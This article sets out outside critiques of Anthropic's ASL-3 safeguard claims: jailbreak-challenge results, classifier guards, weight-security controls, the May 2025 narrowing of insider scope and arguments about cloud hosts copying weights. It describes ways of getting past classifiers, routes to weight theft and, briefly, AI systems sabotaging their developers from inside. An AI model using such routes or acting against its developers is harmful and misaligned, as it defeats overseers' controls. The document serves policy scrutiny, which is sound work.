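# Outside critiques of AI developers' claims that their ASL-3-level safeguards are adequate

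## What developers claim when they declare a model adequately protected

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier of protections that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, applies to models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Its deployment standard guards against people who misuse a model through ordinary access, and its security standard guards against people who try to steal it. Anthropic first activated both standards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and declared that its measures met them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar tiers under other names. Researchers, watchdog groups, other companies and governments have since publicly disputed some of these declarations.

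When a developer declares a model adequately protected, it is making a safeguard determination, which is a formal finding that the protections around the model meet the standard in the developer's own safety policy. This is a narrower claim than "this model is safe", because developers deliberately limit it to certain harms and attackers.

### Weights, jailbreaks, classifier guards and uplift

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic gave this as the reason for guarding the weights when it announced ASL-3.

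A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so an attacker doesn't need to steal the model. A jailbreak that gets one answer and fails on the next question is of limited use to someone building a weapon, so developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which reliably unblock a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls a universal jailbreak "highly effective" only if it also leaves the model's abilities mostly intact, since many methods that get an answer also make it vaguer or wrong.

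Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks are common. A classifier guard adds a second barrier. It is a separate AI system that checks both user messages and the model's replies, and blocks a defined range of harmful content. An attacker then has to get past the model and the classifier at once.

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond what other tools already give, so it depends heavily on which tools are chosen as the baseline. A model that recites a textbook provides little uplift over a library, but one that can tell a novice why a lab culture died might provide a lot.

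### From a capability finding to a safeguard determination

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, ties levels of protection to levels of model capability. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, was the one in force for the first ASL-3 declaration. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with version 3.0 that February, and Anthropic put version 3.4 into effect on July 8, 2026.)

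The policy's most important threshold for ASL-3 is CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic measures that help against the online resources available in 2023 and assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. A model that crosses CBRN-3 must meet both ASL-3 standards. A separate threshold, for models that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, requires only the security standard.

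Anthropic has to show that a model is well short of the threshold, using tests on versions without safety training. If it cannot, it promises to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold and apply stronger protections.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3, though it had not concluded that it had. It called the activation "a precautionary, provisional action". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, stayed at ASL-2, the baseline tier.

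Anthropic's policy requires the full ASL-3 protections for any model the company cannot clear, so they were mandatory here even though Anthropic called the step "precautionary" and reserved the right to remove them if further testing cleared the model. Uncertainty about the model's capabilities did not lower the standard for its safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make both the capability finding and the safeguard determination. For the capability finding, an internal team (the Frontier Red Team) tests the model and writes a report, which a second internal team criticizes. For the safeguard determination, staff compile a Safeguards Report arguing that the standard is met. Anthropic also committed to sharing the decision with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults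 on changes to the policy, before going ahead. It committed to seeking comments from outside experts too, generally to improve later assessments, though for high-stakes issues it said it would likely seek them before deciding.

Anthropic judged its own compliance. Its policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work. Where the policy's text is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what it means. A negative finding would require Anthropic to put equivalent interim measures in place or, failing that, to withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic also could not train models of comparable or greater capability without meeting the security standard. These facts don't show that the May 2025 finding was wrong, but they explain why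 outsiders wanted to see the evidence.

### The two ASL-3 standards

The deployment standard asks whether Anthropic's measures make it robust "to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To show this, Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria:

1. **Threat modeling.** Make a compelling case that it has sufficiently mapped the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system.
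2. **Defense in depth.** Build layers, each able to catch attempts that slip past the one before.
3. **Red-teaming.** Have people attack the system, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
4. **Rapid remediation.** Show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully add to an adversary's ability to cause catastrophe.
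5. **Monitoring.** State in advance what evidence would show that the system is within the accepted range of risk, and review performance regularly.
6. **Trusted users.** Set criteria for giving vetted users a version with weaker safeguards, and show that other controls make up the difference.
7. **Third-party environments.** Document how the model meets all of this when it runs on a partner's systems.

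A critic with a working jailbreak would naturally cite the third criterion, which relies on words of degree such as "highly unlikely", "consistently" and "greatly". Anthropic confirms in a footnote that it did not set a pass mark or specify how many hours or what level of access testers should have. It reasoned that any sensible pass mark would depend on other things, such as how quickly the company can spot and patch a jailbreak. That is a fair point about layered defenses, but it also means that a single successful jailbreak does not by itself show that Anthropic missed the standard, and that no particular test score would show that it met it.

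To meet the security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights. The policy loosely defines "most" by listing which attackers count.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | State-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with novel attack chains or a compromised insider |
| Criminal hacker groups and organized cybercrime groups | Roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build novel attacks on previously unknown software flaws |
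| Terrorist organizations | Sophisticated insiders |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders compromised by a state |
| Basic insiders | |
| State-sponsored programs using broad, non-targeted techniques | |

In that month's version of the policy, Anthropic had redrawn the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders, which depends on their access to the systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no lasting or temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic left out states and the best-equipped private groups, saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

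The security standard has its own four criteria, which require Anthropic to model the threats, follow and where necessary extend industry security frameworks, plan audits, and document how the weights stay protected in partners' environments. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security and related areas, one of the few numbers in the policy. The audit criterion requires plans to audit the program and report the findings to management, but not to publish them.

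### The evidence behind the May 2025 declaration

Anthropic published two documents to support its claim that its ASL-3 safeguards are adequate. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers both the deployment and security standards. The separate Deployment Safeguards Report, a redacted version of an internal report, discusses misuse in more detail.

Classifier guards are the core of the misuse defense. To build them, Anthropic's researchers defined three categories of use (prohibited, permissible but close to the threat, and plainly permissible), had AI models generate example conversations for each, and trained language models on the examples to block harmful conversations. For Opus 4, the guards covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote, but its announcement referred more loosely to blocking harmful CBRN information, and at least one critic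 later misunderstood the limit.

Slower safeguards supplement the classifiers. Offline monitoring runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic, so it cannot stop a conversation in progress, but it can reveal jailbreaks that got through. A bug bounty pays people to report universal jailbreaks, with rewards that Anthropic says ran from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* introduced the bounty in a pre-launch form with the security firm HackerOne. The company also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer, and it let vetted organizations with a legitimate need use the model without some of the blocks.

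The most vivid evidence of how well the safeguards worked came from a public challenge in which contestants tried to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The answers they obtained tended to contain less useful detail than those of an unguarded model, though Anthropic conceded that much of this gap probably arose because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

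These results apply only imperfectly to Opus 4. The contestants attacked an earlier system trained on chemistry, while the deployed system covered biology. Anthropic also made the deployed classifiers smaller and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the challenge results suggested.

Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the system about to ship. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 prompts, and the system blocked 99.7% of them. The new classifiers also caught 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. These results are good, but both tests used attacks Anthropic already knew about. Human testers of the newer classifiers, including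 bounty participants, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had fixes.

Anthropic's case also relied on how quickly it could make such fixes. In one experiment, its researchers split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model produce variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the result. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The new classifier took 30–40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, although deploying it could take days.

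Anthropic declined to set a numerical target for how much failure the standard allows, arguing that nobody can base estimates of the risk of AI-assisted CBRN attacks on real-world statistics. It instead adopted a "largely qualitative interpretation", which meant identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring defenses against unlikely paths too, or safeguards that never fail, but rejected those readings as disproportionate.

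Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available 10–20% of the time or less, and it regarded its safeguards as adequate even at the top of that range. This is less of a concern if Anthropic is right that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, because a jailbreak that stops working within days would not help much. But Anthropic admitted some uncertainty. A novice might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out alone, and Anthropic claimed a lower level of protection against that threat.

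An outsider cannot check two of the seven criteria at all from the published documents. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models for fear of helping attackers, and its documentation on partners' environments on grounds of confidentiality. For monitoring, the public report lists things to watch for and gives the Responsible Scaling Officer 30 days to investigate and correct a material change, but it sets no threshold at which the system would count as having failed.

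The security evidence is thinner still, and of a different type. It consists mostly of descriptions of controls. Anthropic reported more than 100 new ones and singled out a few:

- **Egress limits** cap the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. They exploit the sheer size of the file. If a set of weights took up one terabyte (a made-up figure) and an attacker could send out one megabyte per second unnoticed, the theft would take more than eleven days. Anthropic gave neither its file sizes nor its limits, and it described the controls as preliminary: it expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.
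- **Two-party control** means that an employee who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires by itself.
- **Software allowlisting** stops unapproved programs from running on company devices, and stricter review applies to changes in sensitive code.

Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% range. It listed standard industry certifications and wrote that outside auditors of the initial ASL-3 design had made important suggestions for improvement, but it did not publish the audits or say what the suggestions were. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls, so some existed when it made the declaration.

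A reader could find Anthropic's list of the security measures it had built plausible, but could not tell from it whether they would stop a competent criminal group from stealing the weights, which is what the standard is about. Companies have good reasons not to publish their penetration test results, but the public was being asked to take the security finding largely on trust, more so than the finding on misuse.

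### The comparable tiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High is the tier comparable to ASL-3. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered (Anthropic's baseline is 2023). It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

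Before releasing a High-capability model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also meet a High standard for security controls. If a model has High cybersecurity capability and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, the company must also have safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

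In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The reasoning in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) closely resembles Anthropic's for Opus 4. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI regarded as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Because OpenAI could not rule the capability out, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to refuse destructive requests, a two-stage monitor on conversations, penalties that build up on suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. OpenAI published a summary of the full Safeguards Report that its Safety Advisory Group relied on.

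Critical, the tier above, covers qualitatively new dangers and requires safeguards even during a model's development. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) uses Critical Capability Levels, which are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one, despite the name. The CBRN level, for instance, covers uplift to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to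 an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before external release.

To protect model weights, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" at its CBRN and cyber levels. This is the second level on a scale by the research organization RAND, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But the company may instead judge its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching what others apply to similar models. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new security level but criticized the framework for its thin governance section and continued dependence on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

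All three companies also allow themselves to take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may consider how well other developers protect models of similar capability when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic kept a similar option in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy.

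## A security requirement narrowed days before it was declared met

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against theft by some of the company's own employees. Anthropic announced that it met the standard eight days later, on May 22 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anyone could check the change by comparing two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic keeps old versions on its website.

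### The change to the footnote

In both versions, Anthropic lists internal employees among the attackers it must be protected against, then limits that promise in a footnote. Anthropic rewrote the footnote in the May revision. The left column below shows the promise in version 2.1, and the right column shows it in version 2.2.

| | Version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
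| Insider risk to mitigate | Most of it | "Basic" insider risk |
| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access |
| Further work on insiders | Part of preparing for ASL-4 | Part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

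The old wording put an employee out of scope only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but under the new wording either is enough. "Sophisticated" also now refers to a person's access rather than their skill, so an ordinary engineer who is allowed to request an afternoon's access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its public version history, but stated there that the earlier exclusion had been narrower. Nobody disputes that the change weakened the requirement, but there is disagreement about by how much and why Anthropic made it that week.

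### Who the change covered

On May 23, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a page of short posts that he had started the year before. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not published how many employees could get the relevant access or explained what "systems that process model weights" are. His own guess was that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff, since people who train and modify models need to do more than send them messages. In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but gave no figure. (The wording also leaves it unclear whether staff at the cloud companies that host the models count as insiders.)

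Greenblatt also argued that Anthropic could not easily drop protection against insiders and still stop outsiders. Organized cybercrime groups remain in scope, and they typically break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. A gang that took over the laptop of an engineer who can request access to the weights would have the same access as the engineer, even though the gang is in scope and the engineer is not. Anthropic listed employee devices first among the six attack routes in its threat model, and the list also includes coercing employees to help.

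Anthropic could reasonably reply that an outside criminal stays in scope no matter whose account he uses, and that two-party control over weight access is partly meant for this situation. Anthropic wrote that this control makes the compromise of any single account less likely to expose the weights. But the second person may not be able to tell whether a plausible request from a colleague's account came from the colleague or a thief. Controls that reliably stopped the thief would therefore stop many dishonest engineers too. An engineer has some advantages over a hacker, such as knowing the systems and holding the physical security key, but the two problems overlap enough that a company well protected against organized crime should have been able to promise more about its own staff than version 2.2 does.

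The change also makes it harder for employees to judge the company's security. Greenblatt pointed out that one of the easiest tests for a security-minded employee is to ask how easily they could steal the weights. The answer "quite easily" is evidence that the company is failing a standard that covers employees, but it proves nothing under the standard in force after May 14, which leaves out anyone with access. A worried employee therefore has a harder time convincing colleagues that something is wrong. This matters because employees with access are best placed to notice that the weights are easy to steal, and Anthropic relies partly on its staff to enforce the policy. It lets them report suspected noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

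The people left out of the standard are still subject to some safeguards. Two-party control applies to anyone who wants access to weights, including people the standard calls sophisticated. Anthropic also promised in its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, to keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats". But the company no longer has to show that those defenses work before releasing a model that requires ASL-3.

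### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic justified the narrower scope separately for each of the two capability thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, which concerns novices making weapons of mass destruction, it reasoned that the danger comes from many people having access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to cause that, and reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model do not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's job, it reasoned that the main danger is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

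Greenblatt disagreed on both, though not equally strongly. On weapons, he replied that people may steal a model for other reasons, especially as models become more valuable, and that a stolen model could then spread widely. He added that the risk would grow as people found better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Still, he said he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less for this threshold.

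His point about spread exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument. The number of employees who could steal a model affects how likely a theft is, but does not limit the damage afterwards. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded copy, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears. And if theft adds so little to the weapons risk, it is unclear why CBRN-3 should require the ASL-3 security standard at all. Anthropic could answer that criminals outnumber its employees and are more likely to try, which is probably true, but then its case depends on a headcount it did not publish.

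Greenblatt thought Anthropic was wrong about AI research. He argued that a model that can replace an entry-level researcher could seriously speed up AI development, because it is fast, cheap and, in some narrow areas, better than any human. A hostile or less careful developer that stole such a model would get the same speedup. He guessed that a model just past the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast.

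He added that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the point where ASL-4 begins, and that point is far away. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 once a model could substantially help a state weapons program, or could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It defined the second as fitting two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024, into one. By its estimate, that means growth of roughly 1,000 times in effective training compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) in a single year, when the average had been about 35 times. Greenblatt estimated that AI might be speeding up AI research about fivefold before Anthropic had to upgrade its security, and that delays in measuring the speed-up could make matters worse. He wanted ASL-4 security to start at the entry-level-researcher threshold instead. (ASL-3 has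 in fact had a long life: according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy keeps it as the minimum for chemical and biological weapons.)

The objection about AI research is the stronger one, but it mattered less in May 2025 because Anthropic was protecting Claude Opus 4 due to weapons risk, where Greenblatt partly agreed with the company. He wrote that a temporary dip in security for Opus 4 didn't seem like a big deal and that he did not consider the current risk of human extinction high, though he guessed that releasing that generation of models with no protections would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year. His larger worry was that the public would know no more about such decisions once much more dangerous models arrived.

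### Whether Anthropic missed the old requirement

Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, or equivalent interim measures, from the moment it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed it. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic changed the requirement because the protections it had ready met the new version but not the old one. If so, Anthropic may have been breaking its own policy for some time before May 14, which is the most serious part of the critique.

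He listed ways in which Anthropic could have stayed within the rules:

- Its protections met the old requirement for a while but cost too much to keep up. It could also have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A late security assessment, perhaps one that the standard did not require, found weaknesses, and Anthropic used temporary measures until the change. Greenblatt thought it would be bad to depend on last-minute assessments for compliance.
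- Anthropic decided that it could not clear Opus 4 only after May 14, so the old requirement never applied. That would put the decision eight days or less before release. Greenblatt hoped this was not what happened, and said that holding back tests until the bar had dropped would be "especially bad".

Outsiders cannot easily rule out the first two, because the policy allows them to happen in private. Under both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures. Anthropic's example was storing weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. The two executives must share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not with the public. If Anthropic had stored the weights on such a network for a few weeks in the spring of 2025, outsiders would have seen no difference.

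Anthropic's account of the timing is consistent with several of these explanations. Anthropic reported that after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for the next one whether or not testing showed a need. With that much notice, the company seems less likely to have been unprepared, but it also had time to work out which parts of the standard it would struggle to meet. In the announcement, Anthropic gave no date for its decision to launch under ASL-3, writing only that it made the decision "in the lead up to" the release.

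Anthropic may also have changed the requirement because the old promise to mitigate "most insider risk" was vague, a possibility Greenblatt did not list. A strict auditor might have read the promise as covering nearly every employee, while Anthropic might have read it as covering the most likely kinds of theft. The company could have wanted a definition it was sure of meeting before it made a public declaration. That would explain the timing of the change without any breach, but not why Anthropic settled the ambiguity in its own favor.

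Greenblatt's question is fair, since companies rarely relax a rule they meet comfortably. But two versions of a footnote cannot show whether Anthropic was failing the old requirement, meeting it but finding it burdensome, or unsure what it meant. Settling this would require knowing when Anthropic decided it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, how secure the weights were that day, and how many people could request access to them. Greenblatt concluded that the public should place no trust in policies like this one without more outside visibility, auditing and published risk assessments.

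He also gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes with an explanation. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3-level protection, and that their safeguards were much worse. Criticism based on comparing texts is awkward in this respect, because it works best against companies that write down specific promises and keep the old versions available.

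### Late changes and time for comment

On May 26, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Greenblatt with a tentative defense of late changes. He wrote that a company that understood the risks long in advance would have no good reason to lower a requirement at the last minute, but that companies do not understand them that well and learn more as the decision gets closer. An honest company using its best judgment would therefore sometimes conclude that a lower bar was enough. He conceded that biased judgment would produce the same pattern, and that outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. He saw this as a reason to consider replacing voluntary policies with something else, but not to treat them as binding in the meantime. He valued the policies more for showing how a company is thinking than as commitments.

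Greenblatt answered that much of the point of publishing a policy is to let people comment on it in advance and press for improvements. If a company changes the policy just before applying it, people may not have time to understand the change and respond. He wanted a norm that weakening a policy as it comes into use counts against the company by default, particularly without a satisfactory explanation, but he did not want to ban late changes. He noted that Anthropic had not explained the timing. Cotton-Barratt was largely persuaded, and suggested that companies allow a period for public comment before a change takes effect.

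Anthropic's rules contained no such period. Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect and to record the differences in a changelog, which a company could do by posting the new text a day ahead. Cotton-Barratt is right that learning more can justify a lower requirement, but Anthropic's stated reasons for this one are general arguments about how weapons risk and AI sabotage work. They don't depend on anything discovered in May, so they would have been just as good in March, when the company last revised the policy and there was still time to discuss them.

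### The dropped promise to define ASL-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar charge about a different promise on the day Opus 4 came out. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, he recalled that Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". He wrote that Anthropic was now treating a model as ASL-3, although its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

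A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Lovely updated the article with this response. He also corrected the impression that Anthropic had never disclosed the change. The main version history did not flag it, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it. He maintained that the 2023 promise had been more specific, because it covered both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds.

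Anthropic was right about the thresholds, since version 2.2 set out how much help to state weapons programs and how much acceleration of AI progress would call for ASL-4 protections. (The threshold named AI R&D-4, despite its number, requires only ASL-3 security plus a written argument that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.) But Lovely was right about the tests. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic said it had dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website included the new promise but not the one it replaced.

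Part of the confusion came from a change in the meaning of "ASL". In 2023, the term referred to both models and protections, but since October 2024 it has referred only to protections. Version 2.2 does not specify the ASL-4 protections, and Anthropic wrote that it would say more about what the ASL-4 standards involve in a future update. Lovely's statement that the policy did not define ASL-4 was therefore largely right under the newer meaning, though wrong under the older one.

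When the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, carried a copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, given that it had activated ASL-3 only as a precaution. The answer matters little because Anthropic had withdrawn the promise from its policy on March 31, before Opus 4 came out.

More fundamentally, Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson told Obsolete that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose changes and the board has to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process limits one executive's ability to change the policy on a whim, but it does not warn outsiders or let the Trust veto changes. Lovely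 accepted that companies should update their policies as they learn, but he wanted them to distinguish between clarifying a detail and going back on a promise, and to flag the latter prominently.

Greenblatt posted a link to his own critique under the forum copy. The reply there linked to Lovely's account on X and called the change to the insider rule "a more significant walkback" than the one in the article.

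## Whether cloud hosts could take the weights they run

Anthropic runs Claude largely on other companies' computers, so copies of the weights are in buildings that Anthropic does not control. Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that this violates the company's own security standard. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted it there in November, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. He cited no inside documents and relied on the text of version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the places where customers can use Claude, and what security specialists generally believe about hardware.

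Habryka credited Zach Stein-Perlman, another AI safety researcher, with publicly raising the issue more than two months earlier. Stein-Perlman's short note linked to a paper in which Anthropic describes how to protect a model from the owner of the machine it runs on. That paper became Habryka's main technical evidence. Habryka had also privately sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before publishing it.

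### The argument

Habryka's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic promises to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. An espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive behind it, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
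4. A competent team with that access could probably copy the weights.
5. So Anthropic is probably not highly protected against these teams, and is probably breaking its promise.

Premise 2 is the most likely to be true. Habryka inferred it from the many cloud regions in which Amazon and Google offer Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement that it would offer the model too. A list of regions doesn't prove that each one holds a copy of the weights, but the argument requires only that each host have a copy in one data center. Neither of the Anthropic employees who replied disputed the premise.

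For premise 3, Habryka pointed out that a cloud customer can check very little. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in the data centers or tamper-proof records of who had touched the machines. Even if it did, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered everything or that the machines were where the host claimed. A host could alter its access logs, or secretly redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine its own team had prepared.

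Premise 4 depends on the fact that a company can store weights in encrypted form, but a machine normally has to decrypt them into its memory to run the model. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to copy that memory. Confidential inference means running a model so that even the machine's operator cannot read what is inside, mostly by using special hardware. Anthropic's paper describes what this would require. Habryka wrote that most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centers, and he took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not yet have them all.

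This evidence is reasonable but indirect. A company can publish recommendations it has already put into effect with its own suppliers, though a company that had solved such a hard problem would have good commercial reasons to announce it.

Most of the dispute was about premise 1, which is a claim about what a document means. Habryka himself considered one possible exception. Version 2.2 excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks on unknown software flaws. He doubted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among them, because this theft would not require such an attack, and because a list that included them would also have to include many similarly skilled organizations and would soon exceed ten.

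His second reason is better than his first. The exception applies to groups *capable* of such attacks, whether or not they carry them out, and Google surely is capable. Anthropic made the exception because it expected the model to add little to these groups' ability to do harm. That reasoning also fits the hosts fairly well, since a company that trains its own frontier models doesn't need Claude's help to become dangerous. Anthropic could have made this defense, but its employees made a different one in their public replies.

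### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied on the forum that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and that it had made no exceptions for any of the hosts Habryka named. He wrote that he would agree Anthropic was in violation if it had. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

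Clinton denied the conclusion without saying which premise was wrong. His answer also leaves open the possibility that Anthropic applies the standard everywhere but still can't stop Amazon, if the standard doesn't require protection from the host itself. Habryka therefore asked the narrower question of whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with their senior executives' support. If so, Habryka wrote, Anthropic was meeting its commitment on this point.

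According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May 2025 policy change had dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record. That change had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. Unlike the public defense, this reply disputes premise 1 by treating people at the hosts as insiders whom Anthropic never promised to stop. It leaves open whether they could take the weights.

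Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made this second defense in public. He wrote that the May change had put the scenario out of scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at the cloud partners. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve the theft while AI capabilities were anywhere near their level at the time.

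### Who counts as an insider

Habryka thought "insider" plainly meant someone who works at Anthropic, or at most a contractor. The layout of version 2.2 supports his reading. Anthropic defines basic and sophisticated insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the same list has corporate espionage teams as a separate item. A footnote about employees would be an odd place to make an exception for other companies.

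He also argued that the wider meaning would lead to absurd results. Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive, accept a promise not to use them, and still comply, because the chief executive would now be an insider with access. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic would treat a theft as a security incident even if the ASL-3 standard didn't cover the attacker. That is true, but an incident response begins after the weights have been stolen, and the dispute was about what Anthropic had promised to prevent before releasing a model.

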